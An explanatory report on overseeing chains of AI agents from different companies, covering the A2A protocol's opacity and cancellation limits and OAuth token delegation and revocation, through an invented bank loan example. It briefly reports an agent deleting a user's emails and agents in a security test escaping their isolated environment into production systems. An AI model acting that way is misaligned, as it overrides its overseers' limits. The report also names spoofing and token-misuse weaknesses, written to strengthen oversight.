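# Human oversight when one company's AI agent delegates work to another company's agent

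## How agents of different companies come to work together, and what oversight requires

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools or other agents. Companies use agents to answer customers, process documents and write code, and some have begun to let their agents delegate work to other companies' agents. A travel assistant, for instance, can send a request to a travel company's booking agent, which may pass part of the job to another agent. The firms and agents that handle a task form a chain, in which each can identify at least the next one. Human oversight of AI usually means that someone inside one organisation monitors a system and can intervene. In a chain, the action that needs monitoring may happen at another firm, where that person has no access or authority.

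*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. A language model plans how to make progress on the task, the surrounding software carries out the chosen action, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats. This loop distinguishes an agent from a single exchange with a chatbot. It also makes an agent harder to supervise than older automation, because nobody writes out the steps beforehand. Each step depends on the results of earlier ones, including what other agents send back.

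### Tools, sub-agents and other companies' agents

When an agent uses an ordinary tool, such as a database search, it sends a narrow request and fixed code returns a result. A sub-agent has more freedom because it runs its own loop, but the firm that runs the main agent also runs the sub-agent and can read its logs, change its instructions or switch it off. Coding products already start sub-agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

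When an agent delegates work to another company's agent, the called agent has latitude in how it does the work, but the caller doesn't control it. The main open standard for such calls is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different makers find each other and exchange tasks. Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that the calling side sees only what the called agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. A separate standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), covers tools. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer, which connects an agent to internal tools and databases, and A2A as the horizontal layer, which connects peer agents. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a service that a firm reaches as a "tool" at another company's address may itself use an agent, and the caller may have no way to tell.

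Companies want some of this opacity. *Unlocking the agent-to-agent AI opportunity* (2026), an article from the large Australian bank CommBank, describes it as an advantage that two agents can interact without sharing proprietary logic, so each firm's systems stay separate. A company that sells income checks, for example, has little reason to show its customers how it performs them.

Firms connect their agents because they buy them from different providers. In Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), Google Cloud's Rao Surapaneni says the original idea behind A2A came from customers deploying agents from several technology providers that all had to work together. Before a common standard existed, engineers had to write a separate connection for each pair of agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, says in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026)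 that these connections accounted for more of the expense than the agents did. Buying a specialist's agent also saves a firm from having to develop the expertise itself.

Companies use agents to save labour. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners who had agents in use or in pilot, and found that 80% named higher productivity as a reason for using them and 72% named fewer hours of human work. Much of the work that firms would like to hand over, such as invoice matching, procurement approvals and logistics, already involves other companies. The hours saved there include time when a clerk would have looked at the documents and noticed anything odd.

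### Seeing, stopping and undoing

A human overseer is a person whom a firm assigns to watch an AI system and who can intervene in what it does. The overseer must be able to see the system's actions, stop them in time, and undo their effects. A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others.

CommBank describes an employee who asks an assistant for a flight to Melbourne and gets a booking to Brisbane. She can see the mistake when she reads the confirmation, but by then it is too late to stop the booking, and whether she can undo it depends on the travel company's terms. If her employer had put a strict limit on the payment card, it would have stopped an expensive booking even with nobody watching. A right to a refund would let her undo a purchase that she had neither seen nor been able to stop. Speed widens the gap between seeing a mistake and being able to stop it. In the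 same article, CommBank warns of an agent that books 100 flights in two minutes. An overseer who opens the first confirmation in the third minute is too late to stop any of them.

Reid and colleagues recount a real case in which Meta's alignment director watched her own OpenClaw agent delete all her emails. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent with broad freedom to act. The director could see clearly what was happening, but this did not prevent the deletion.

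Products on the market provide the three abilities unevenly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found a way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others act autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and 12 of the 30 offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. On some business platforms, customers can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so they cannot halt one faulty task alone. Some functions may be undocumented, so these counts probably understate what customers have. But a survey of businesses also suggests that some lack controls. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21% of enterprises cannot halt runaway spending by their agents in real time.

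Firms also choose when a human gets involved. Sam Hemphill, the executive CommBank quotes, distinguishes approval before a workflow completes, general supervision without intervention at each step, and spot checks on finished work. Prior approval gives the overseer a chance to stop an action but sacrifices most of the speed. Spot checks happen after the work is done, so the firm can correct a problem they catch only if it can still undo the result.

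All of that applies within a single firm, but Reid and colleagues identify two further conditions between firms. First, each organisation's logs and monitoring cover only its own systems and are not connected to other organisations' by default, which limits what an overseer can see. Second, once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation or sent it data, its firm cannot reverse that alone and must rely on the other side's cooperation, a contract or a court, all of which work at human speed. A firm has full control over its own agents, while contracts or platform terms may cover a partner's agents and possibly nothing covers an unknown agent on the open web.

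### A loan decision that depends on four companies

In an invented example, bank A runs an agent that decides consumer loan applications, one every six seconds. For each application, it calls company B's agent to verify the applicant's income. B's agent sends the applicant's payslip to company C's agent, which reads it and returns the figures. B's agent then reports a monthly income to the bank, and the bank's agent grants or refuses the loan. B and C both run their agents on a model that company D supplies.

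Bank A has a contract with B that allows B to use subcontractors. It has no contract with C or D.

| Firm | What it can observe | What it does not know | Who works there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | The application, the income that B reports, the decision | That C read the payslip, and which model B uses | A lending officer who watches refusal rates and samples decisions |
| Company B | The payslip, C's figures, the income reported to A | Whether A granted the loan | A support team that answers client banks |
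| Company C | The payslip and the figures taken from it | Which bank asked, and for what purpose | An engineer on call for faults |
| Company D | Traffic from B's and C's accounts | That both accounts serve the same application | A team that watches for outages and misuse |

One day C's agent starts to misread one payslip format, mistaking two weeks' pay for a month's. An applicant who receives 1,200 euros every two weeks earns 2,600 euros a month, since there are 26 such payments in a year, but B's agent now reports 1,200 and the bank's agent refuses the loan. If one application in twenty includes a payslip in this format, 30 decisions an hour, or 240 in an eight-hour day, are based on a wrong income. All of those applicants are wrongly refused except the ones who would have failed anyway.

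No alarm goes off, because every request gets a prompt answer in the correct form. The bank's refusal rate rises by at most five percentage points, which the lending officer might attribute to the season. The bank has the payslips, but nobody there opens them because it pays B to do that. B could have its own agent check C's figures, but an agent on the same model may well make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues expect companies that deal with each other to use the same few commercial models, and point out that a firm cannot observe this unless an agreement requires disclosure. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

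The power to intervene is spread along the chain. C's engineer could repair the fault but does not see the refused applicants. The lending officer could pause the loan agent and reopen old refusals, but has no list of those the fault affected, and reopening a file does little for someone who has since borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. B could stop using C. D could cut off access to its model, but that would halt B, C and any other customer that lost access.

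The user is whoever gives an agent a task, here the applicant who fills in the bank's form. The deployer uses an agent in its own business, as bank A does. The provider makes an agent and offers it under its own name, as B and C do. Bank A is also a provider if it built the loan agent itself. The model supplier, D, trains the underlying model. These are the plain meanings of the terms; EU law defines "provider" and "deployer" exactly and attaches duties to each.

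Control over an agent is split between companies even before another company's agent is involved. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents on OpenAI's models. Customers can use Breeze in ways HubSpot cannot foresee, and they cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

### How common such chains are in late 2026

Agents in general have spread widely, at least in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's yearly survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above a billion dollars are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Many firms limit what agents may do. *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let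 agents look up information but not take action.

Calls from one company's agent to another's are much less common. Announcements are a poor guide to how common they are, because an organisation can support a standard without using it with other companies, or at all. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in supply chains, finance and insurance, but does not name any two companies whose agents work together.

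The best available measurement is *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), which probed 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards, the public descriptions that advertise A2A agents. It found only 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The search would miss agents that partners list in private registries or connect directly, as a bank and its supplier probably would. A published card also shows only that an agent is on offer, and some of the 310 may never have been used. The agent index also suggests that A2A adoption is limited. Six of its 30 agents supported A2A, all of them business platforms, while 20 supported MCP.

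Some agents from different companies already work together in live use. The clearest named case is Huawei, which uses A2A to connect Celia, its phones' built-in assistant, with agents inside other firms' apps. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect, letting users start messages and calls through Celia. Hemphill also mentions "increasing examples" between organisations but does not name them. Other reports of production use concern a single firm. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how the cloud company Eon adopted the protocol to link specialist agents of its own internal assistant. Consumers' personal agents have also begun to message each other. Hylak's (2026) *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* reproduces a post by a man whose agent asked his sister's agent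 for her Netflix code, though both agents were the same company's product.

On this evidence, some parts of the loan example are more realistic than others. Companies commonly share a model supplier today, as B and C do. Finance is also a likely setting, since 44% of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues served finance and banking. A few live systems in other fields already make calls between two companies' agents, like the one from the bank's agent to B's. The further call from B's agent to C's is speculative, because none of the named cases involves more than two companies.

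In several of the best-known commercial cases, one company's agent still deals with a human at the other company. Reid and colleagues cite Pactum, whose agents negotiate for Walmart, within set limits, with people at its suppliers. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates and book loads by phone and email for operators such as DHL, Ryder and Flexport, and the carriers who take the calls are still mostly people. A supplier's sales manager can query an absurd offer or call somebody at Walmart, which provides a check that neither company designed. This is consistent with 2025 data from a survey by Pan and colleagues, in which 92.5% of deployed agents mainly served humans and only about 8% served other software or agents. But the Australian study regards an agent on the supplier's side as a near-term extension of a system that already works, and once a supplier uses one, the sales manager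 may no longer see the offer.

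## The Agent2Agent protocol: what a caller can see and cancel

In the loan example, A2A gives bank A an agreed way to send B's agent a payslip, follow the check and collect the result. The protocol's rules also determine what the bank's lending officer can see and stop, unless the two firms agree on something more.

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it in June to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow among the founding members. IBM merged its own Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025. According to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), the text of version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, and the project moved on 17 August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Version 1.0.1 came out in May 2026 and appears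 to be the latest release. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still list 1.0.0 as the version its integration software supported on 2 November, which suggests that no version 1.1 had replaced it.

A 2025 comparison by the A2A project uses a car repair shop to show what MCP and A2A are each for. A mechanic agent uses MCP to run a diagnostic scanner or raise the platform lift, since these tools take fixed inputs and behave predictably. It uses A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a part is in stock. The mechanic agent got the job from a shop manager agent, which may have learned of a rattling noise from the customer's own assistant. So the designers had chains of several agents in mind early on.

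### One income check, from A to B to C

B's agent has an agent card, a file at a fixed address on B's domain. The card gives the agent's name, description and version, where to reach it, how callers must identify themselves, and a list of skills, such as verifying income. B may sign the card digitally, which lets the bank check that nobody has altered it since. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare points out that a valid signature does not prove that the company behind it deserves trust. Without a signature, an attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, and the bank's agent would send payslips to a stranger. The card has no field for the other firms B relies on, or for the model behind its agent.

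The bank's agent reads the card and sends a message, which can contain text, files and structured data. Here it contains a short request to verify the applicant's monthly income, with the payslip attached. B's agent then chooses between two kinds of reply, regardless of the bank's preference. It may answer a simple request with a message, which leaves the bank no task to follow or cancel. Otherwise it opens a task, gives it an identifier and tracks its state.

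The A2A specification defines nine task states. For the income check, they mean the following.

| State | What the bank learns | Can the bank still ask B to cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | B has acknowledged the request | Yes |
| Working | B's agent is processing it | Yes |
| Input required | B's agent needs more information, such as a missing page | Yes |
| Authorisation required | B's agent needs a credential or an approval | Yes |
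| Completed | The result is ready | No |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | No |
| Canceled | B has recorded a cancellation | No |
| Rejected | B's agent has declined the task, at the start or later | No |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | Unclear |

The bank's agent can learn of changes by asking B repeatedly, by keeping a connection open for B to stream updates, or by giving B an address to send notifications to. B must support repeated requests, but streaming and notifications are optional.

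While the bank sees "working", B's agent becomes a caller itself by sending the payslip to C's agent, which opens a second task with its own identifier. C's agent reads the payslip and returns the figures as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output. B's agent works out a monthly income, attaches it to the first task as another artifact and marks that task completed. The bank's agent then grants or refuses the loan. The first task's state never shows that a third company is involved, because "working" covers everything B's agent does, including waiting for C.

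Version 1.0 also added an operation called ListTasks, which returns a caller's own tasks in pages of up to 100. At one application every six seconds, the bank sends B 4,800 income checks in an eight-hour day, so a full list takes 48 pages. The list would help the lending officer reconstruct a day when checks went wrong, if B hasn't deleted the finished tasks, as the protocol allows. But the officer can filter the list only by fields such as state, time and conversation, and the 240 checks with a misread payslip would appear as completed, like the other 4,560.

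### Why the bank cannot see C

The bank's view is limited because of a guiding principle that the A2A specification calls "opaque execution", under which an agent need not reveal its reasoning, its plans or how its tools work. B could still mention C in a status message, or in the free-form metadata that A2A allows on a task. But B doesn't have to, so the bank's officer cannot tell whether B did a check alone or passed it on.

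Knowing the identifier of C's task wouldn't help the officer either. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, an article from AGNTCY, an open-source project that offers identity services for agents, explains that A2A requires an access check on every operation, before any query that might reveal whether a task exists. The bank has no account with C, so C's server would refuse the request. The rule sensibly keeps C's customers from looking at each other's work, but it also shuts out the bank, even though C is reading the payslip of the bank's applicant.

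Even the bank's view of B's work depends on B. If B's agent sends a status message warning that it doesn't recognise the payslip format, the bank's agent may never receive it, even if everyone follows the specification. The specification tells implementers not to rely on messages to deliver critical information. B's agent decides which messages to store, and a caller that loses its connection may permanently miss some of them. An A2A page on business use recommends, but does not require, that firms pass trace identifiers from one agent to the next so they can join up their logs afterwards.

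### What a cancellation does

To cancel a task, the caller sends a CancelTask request with the task's identifier. Under the A2A specification, the called agent's server will try to cancel it, "but success is not guaranteed", because the work may already have finished or failed, or the agent may not support cancellation at that stage. The server returns the task with its updated state, or an error if the task has already ended or the server cannot find it. Repeating the request has no further effect.

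A default setting may keep the bank from cancelling a task at all. Unless the caller asks for an immediate reply, an ordinary A2A request returns only when the task has ended or paused. The bank's agent receives the task's identifier together with the answer, when there is nothing left to cancel. Ghumare discusses this default as a likely cause of timeouts, but it also affects oversight. To provide a working cancel button, a developer has to ask for an immediate reply, use streaming or find the running task through ListTasks. Closing the connection doesn't stop the task, which runs independently of any stream that reports on it.

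Suppose the bank has set this up properly, but C has a backlog and an income check takes ten minutes. In the second minute, the applicant withdraws the application and asks the bank to stop processing the payslip. The bank's agent sends CancelTask to B, and B's server marks the task as canceled. C's task is separate, and the bank cannot reach it. B could send C a CancelTask request, but the rules for CancelTask do not require it to. If B does nothing, C's agent opens the payslip in the ninth minute and returns figures the bank no longer needs. If B does send the request, C's server is only required to attempt the cancellation.

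B's own work may also continue after the state changes. *Cancel Agent Task*, from Agno, a framework for building and running agents, warns that the "canceled" status "acknowledges cancellation intent" and does not prove that an active worker has stopped. Agno doesn't support the cancel operation for targets of its RemoteAgent type, which represents an agent running on another server. If B built its service on Agno with C's agent as a RemoteAgent target, B could not use this operation to cancel C's part.

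Other implementers describe similar limits. Redpanda describes cancellation with *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* as "cooperative", meaning the agent receives a signal and has to stop itself. In Strands Agents, another toolkit, cancelling changes the task's state and sends a similar signal, but the agent may still finish its current call to the model. That delay is short and probably harmless in most cases. Agno's warning is more serious because it sets no limit on what the worker may still do.

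The caller also loses its view of the task at this point. "Canceled" is a final state, so B's server must close the stream of updates and refuse further messages about the task. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for this operation on Google's platform, a caller should expect no more updates after a cancellation. If B's worker is still running, the lending officer cannot find out through A2A.

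Some software has lacked cancellation, although the specification requires every implementation to support the CancelTask operation. In January 2026, two months before version 1.0 of the protocol, ryleymao (2026) reported on GitHub that the cancel function in Google's own Agent Development Kit raised a "not implemented" error whenever it was called. The developer's proposed fix, which Google's reviewers were still considering later that month, would have stopped the task but recorded it as failed instead of canceled. A caller cannot check for such gaps in advance, because agent cards have fields for streaming and notification support but none for cancellation.

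Passing a cancellation down a chain of agents takes extra engineering, even inside one organisation. In a developers' forum post, *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents*, sudokpr described three agents that run as separate services and call each other over A2A. The developer wanted a user's click on "cancel" to stop the last agent in the chain. The only reply suggested functions of LangGraph, the framework behind all three agents, including one that cancels a run when the connection drops. The team could build this because it controlled all three services. A bank would have to persuade B to build it, and B would have to persuade C.

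A2A has no operation for undoing a finished task. A finished task also accepts no further messages, so if the bank wants B's agent to delete a payslip or correct a result, it must send the request as a new task, which B's agent may reject. Whether B has to comply depends on the contract and the law.

CancelTask is of little use for the misread payslips, because each check normally ends within seconds and the faulty ones look like the rest. The lending officer can, without anyone else's cooperation, pause the bank's own agent or prevent it from refusing loans on the basis of B's figures. Either step protects the next applicant, but C continues to misread payslips for B's other customers.

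### How an agent asks for permission

An agent sometimes finds partway through a task that it lacks permission for the next step. It may need a token to use another service, or a person's approval before it deletes something. Version 1.0 lets the called agent pause by moving the task to the state TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED, listed as "authorisation required" in the table above. The agent must normally attach a message explaining what it needs. The caller can grant the request, refuse it, negotiate or ask somebody else.

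Suppose the second page of a payslip is missing, and C's agent could fetch it from the employer's payroll website if the applicant agreed. C's agent pauses its task and explains why. B's agent cannot give the applicant's consent, so it pauses its own task and passes the explanation on to the bank's agent. The bank's agent sees the paused task and alerts the lending officer, who contacts the applicant. The request reaches a person at the bank even though neither C nor the bank knows how to contact the other. The specification explicitly describes passing a request up the chain in this way, but it describes no equivalent for passing a CancelTask request down the chain.

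The request will not always reach the bank. C's agent decides whether a step exceeds its authority, and it continues if it determines that it has permission. It may also ask a human directly, perhaps C's own engineer, and the specification treats going through the caller as a fallback. B's agent may settle the matter without telling the bank. A pause therefore lets the lending officer intervene only if every agent further down the chain passes the question up.

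Once the applicant agrees, the credential should go straight to C's agent over a separate secure channel. If it were passed back through the chain, every agent in between could read it unless the firms encrypted it. Sending it directly makes the work harder for the callers to track, because C's agent may resume as soon as it has the credential and they may not notice. The specification advises callers to keep a stream open, register for notifications or keep checking the task.

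According to the working draft that AGNTCY quotes, which goes beyond the released text, A2A "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the permission a caller grants. An applicant who agrees to let C's agent retrieve one page might therefore give it access to that page for a minute or to the whole payroll account for a year. Whether the lending officer can later withdraw the permission depends on who issued it and on what terms. Under the draft, an agent must not treat the pause itself as permission or assume that a credential from one pause covers later messages in the same task.

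A2A also does not tie the credential to the task that prompted it, so C's agent could reuse it for another check on the same applicant unless the issuer has prevented this. AGNTCY describes a credential that would name the task, the permitted action and an expiry time, but does not issue one yet.

Another gap is that an A2A message has no field that names the requested operation. An MCP request names the tool it calls, so a firm can list the permitted tools and have software block everything else. An A2A agent card lists skills, but the caller cannot select one in its request, and the called agent infers the requested task from the text and attachments. Software at the boundary between the bank and B therefore has no label to compare with a list of permitted operations, so a person or another model has to interpret the text.

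AGNTCY suggests an optional extension to the protocol in which the caller declares the operation it wants. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions, since otherwise an agent could gain permissions by claiming to have them. No one had registered such an extension by August 2026.

AGNTCY has an interest in these gaps because its identity service would fill part of them. To illustrate the harm they can cause, its article cites an OpenAI security test in which agents with a legitimate goal escaped their isolated test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The example supports the argument less than it appears to, because it did not involve a chain of A2A agents and the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. A credential limited to one task restrains an agent that asks for access, but would not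 necessarily have stopped agents that broke in. The argument about permissions holds without the example, since someone who gives an approval with no defined scope or end cannot know what they have allowed or for how long.

### The designers' reasons, and how well they hold up

One reason for opacity is to protect trade secrets, a benefit that CommBank welcomed and the A2A project also promises on its home page. This is a good reason for B to hide how it estimates income from irregular payslips, and B would probably not use a protocol that forced it to reveal its method. But B could tell the lending officer that C holds the payslip, or relay a cancellation, without disclosing how either firm works. B might still prefer to keep C's name private so that the bank doesn't go to C directly. That commercial interest is understandable, but it seems a weak reason not to tell the bank who handles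 its applicants' data.

The designers also wanted companies to be able to keep their existing tools for encryption, identity checks and monitoring, so the protocol treats a remote agent as an ordinary web application, according to the A2A page on business use. This works well for identifying the caller. B's server can verify the bank's agent, and C's server can verify B's.

It works less well for deciding what may happen next. An ordinary web service performs a known operation, so permission to call it largely settles what it will do. An agent chooses its steps after the call. B's server can confirm that the request came from the bank, and C's server can confirm that the request came from B, even if neither checks whether the bank has agreed to C's involvement. AGNTCY similarly notes that the usual registration of software clients limits what a client may ask for but does not tie its authority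 to the purpose or duration of a task.

A better reason to leave authorisation rules to implementers is that agents do very different tasks. The specification's sample agent plans driving routes, and a rule strict enough for payslips would be far too strict for a request to avoid toll roads. But A2A could still require every approval to state what it covers and when it ends, and let the firms decide both. The bank might then limit an approval to one page for five minutes, while the firm running the route planner might let one cover a whole account for a year.

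Light requirements also make a standard easier to adopt. The Agentic AI Foundation counts more than 150 supporting organisations, including direct competitors, though nobody can know how many would have stayed away from a stricter protocol. The survey by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues showed that this support has not yet produced many publicly advertised agents. The missing function in Google's kit is perhaps better evidence that the designers were right to be cautious. If developers don't implement basic cancellation, they are unlikely to follow a rule that they pass cancellations on to other companies.

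Requiring companies to disclose how their agents handle delegated work would be much less burdensome than requiring them to relay cancellations. The agent card could include fields stating whether the agent passes work to other firms and whether it relays cancellations. A bank could then consider this information when choosing an agent. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation announced plans that included best practices for security and deployment, which might recommend similar disclosures.

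Until then, firms can add such terms themselves. Huawei and Tencent have apparently done so for permissions, since the Agentic AI Foundation describes the messages and calls that Huawei's assistant starts in WeChat as running with "dual authorization". Firms can also use extensions to the protocol, but these give the called agent more control than the caller. B can declare an extension compulsory and turn away callers that don't support it. If the bank asks for an extension that B doesn't support, B's agent should ignore the request and carry on with the task. The bank can check B's card for the extension beforehand and use another provider if it isn't listed, or write the requirement into its contract with B. The contract would give the bank's lending officer a right to know about C, but the officer would still need B's help to stop C.

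## Delegated credentials: limiting and withdrawing another firm's access

Bank A cannot stop C's agent, but it may be able to cut off the data the agent needs. So far in the example, the bank has attached each payslip to its message, which leaves B and C with copies. Suppose the bank instead keeps the payslips on its own document server and sends B's agent only a file reference and a credential. C's agent must then fetch every payslip from the bank, and the bank can refuse access without help from B or C.

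Many such credentials follow OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets the owner of data give other software access without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues a token, and the server that holds the data accepts it. Here the bank runs both servers. A token has a scope, which lists the permitted actions or data, and usually an expiry time. An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, meaning anyone who holds it can use it.

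### How C's agent gets a token from the bank

The bank could give B one token and let B pass it on to C. But the bank's server could not then tell the two companies apart, and C could do everything B can. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, avoids this by letting software exchange one token for another to use in its next call. It is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical rules. In the loan example, the exchange could work as follows.

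1. The bank's loan agent obtains a token for calling B's agent and sends it with the file reference.
2. B's agent presents that token to the bank's authorisation server and asks for one that it can use with C's agent. It sends the new token to C.
3. C's agent presents the token from B, along with a token that proves its own identity, and asks for access to the bank's document server.
4. The authorisation server validates both tokens, applies the bank's policy and issues a final token, with which C's agent fetches the payslip.

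The server can grant less than an agent asks for, or refuse. The final token might look like this, with explanations on the right.

```
{
  "iss": "bank-a/login",            // issuer: bank A's authorisation server
  "aud": "bank-a/documents",        // works only at bank A's document server
  "sub": "bank-a/lending",          // on behalf of the bank's lending desk
  "scope": "payslips:read",         // permits reading payslips, nothing else
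  "iat": 1796119200,                // issued 1 December 2026, 10:00 UTC
  "exp": 1796122800,                // expires 60 minutes later
  "act": {
    "sub": "company-c/agent",       // current actor: C's agent
    "act": {
      "sub": "company-b/agent",     // before it: B's agent
      "act": {
        "sub": "bank-a/loan-agent"  // first in the chain: the bank's agent
      }
    }
  }
}
```

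The nested "act" entries (short for "actor") are the delegation record. They give the lending officer the name of the company that reads the payslips, which A2A does not provide. The record depends on step 3, though. If C's agent presents only the token from B and no proof of its own identity, the result is what Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The request then appears to come from the lending desk itself, and nothing in it identifies C to the document server.

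### Recording a chain and restricting it

A complete record does not by itself make the chain safer. Under the specification, the document server may consider only the current actor and the token's outer fields, such as scope and expiry, when it decides whether to grant access. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only". The server therefore can't let C read payslips when B has sent it but refuse when another firm has. The bank has to enforce such a rule earlier, when C's agent asks for the exchange, and it can use a field called "may_act" to name the party that may act next.

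The token's scope, audience and expiry time restrict access. A careful bank would narrow the scope at each delegation. Its own agent might be allowed to read payslips and update application files, B's agent to read payslips and employer details, and C's agent to read only payslips. Token exchange permits this narrowing but does not require it. If the bank's policy is lax, C's agent could receive the same broad scope as the bank's agent, even with a complete record of each delegation.

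B can also bypass the arrangement. It could give C a bearer token that the bank issued to B. The bank can prevent this by tying each token to a cryptographic key, so that a copy is useless without the key. AGNTCY's published sample credential has a field for this. B could also fetch a payslip under its own name and send C the file, and the bank's log would then show only B. No token format prevents this, because B must be able to read a payslip to check it.

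### Recognising an agent from an unfamiliar company

Step 3 assumes that the bank's authorisation server can recognise C's agent, although the bank has no contract with C. Traditionally, someone at C would register the agent with the bank in advance, exchange a secret and keep it up to date. AGNTCY points out that firms must repeat this for every partner and every agent. If B used ten subcontractors with three agents each, the bank would have to maintain 30 registrations for one supplier.

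Under a newer method, Client ID Metadata Documents, the agent's identifier is a web address on its company's domain. The bank's server looks up the address, finds the agent's public key and checks that the agent holds the matching private one. This requires no registration or shared secret. The method was still an IETF draft when AGNTCY described it in August 2026, but MCP's authorisation rules already recommended it for software that had not been registered beforehand.

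This proves only that the request comes from whoever controls C's domain. The bank still has to decide whether to let C read payslips, and it may never have heard of C. The simplest policy is to refuse every company that B has not declared in advance. A2A does not give B a reason to tell the bank about its subcontractors, but this policy would.

It is also unclear what an agent's identity should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants at the IETF's 127th meeting discussed the difference between software and one running copy of it. If all copies of C's agent share an identity, a bank that wants to withdraw access can block them all at once, including the ones that work properly. If each copy has its own identity, the bank can block one faulty copy, but C's systems may start another a second later under a new identity.

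Flanagan also worries about privacy, since the details agents exchange to establish trust could let services link one person's activities across contexts. This is less of a concern in the loan example than for a personal assistant, because the token above names the lending desk, not the applicant, and C learns the applicant's name from the payslip anyway.

### What happens when the bank withdraws a token

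If the lending officer learns that C's agent is misreading payslips and asks the bank's administrators to revoke the agent's token, the effect depends on how the document server checks tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two common designs.

A self-contained token, like the one shown above, includes everything the document server needs to check it. The server verifies the issuer's signature and the expiry time without contacting the authorisation server. This is fast, but the document server keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires, unless the bank builds a separate channel to notify it of revocations.

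Alternatively, the document server can check the token with the authorisation server each time an agent presents it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this check. The response shows whether the token is active and may include details such as its scope. A revoked token stops working at the next check. To save time, the document server may store responses and reuse them for a while, but it can still accept a revoked token during that period.

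Many systems use short-lived access tokens and a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that an agent uses to get new ones. Revoking the refresh token prevents further renewals, but the current access token may keep working until it expires. Watson (2026) notes that OAuth has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting". Their long life makes them valuable to thieves, as companies found in the Salesloft Drift breach.

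When agents delegate in a chain, exchanging a token creates no lasting link between the old one and the new one, so C's token may remain valid after the bank revokes B's. Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation whether to pass revocations on, and they do not require the new token to expire with the old one. If B's agent received a 60-minute token and C's agent exchanged it in the 59th minute for another 60-minute token, the original permission would last almost two hours. The bank can avoid both problems by capping the expiry time of exchanged tokens and recording which token came from which.

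B cannot use the standard revocation request to withdraw C's token, even if B is the first to discover the fault. Under the rules by Lodderstedt and colleagues, the authorisation server accepts such a request only from the client that received the token. The bank runs that server, so it can invalidate the token itself, but B has to contact the bank first.

### How much access remains after a withdrawal

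The token above lasts 60 minutes and covers all payslips on the document server. If the bank revokes it after 10 minutes and the document server checks it locally, C's agent keeps its access for up to 50 minutes. At ten applications a minute, 500 more arrive in that time, and C's agent could open their payslips as well as any older ones still on the server.

The table compares this with other settings for a case in which C's agent reads each new payslip once and its token is renewed only when it expires.

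| Method | Longest access after withdrawal | Applications arriving meanwhile | Requests to the authorisation server in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked locally | 50 minutes | 500 | 8 |
| 5-minute token, checked locally | 5 minutes | 50 | 96 |
| Live check, answers reused for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 | 960, plus renewals |
| Live check at every reading | Almost none | 0 or 1 | 4,800, plus renewals |

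One payslip in twenty has the format that C's agent misreads, so the 60-minute token would allow about 25 more wrong incomes after the withdrawal, and the 5-minute token would allow two or three.

Live checks add little delay in this case. Even a tenth of a second per check would go unnoticed in a process that handles one application every six seconds, though the delay would matter more for an agent that reads thousands of files a minute. Dependence on the authorisation server is a bigger problem. If that server fails for ten minutes, the document server has to turn C's agent away at once, and 100 applications wait. With 5-minute tokens, the current token expires within the first five minutes, so between 50 and 100 applications wait. With a 60-minute token, there is a five-in-six chance that the outage causes no interruption. The bank could tell its document server to accept tokens whenever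 the authorisation server doesn't respond, but an attacker who blocked the checks could then keep using a revoked token.

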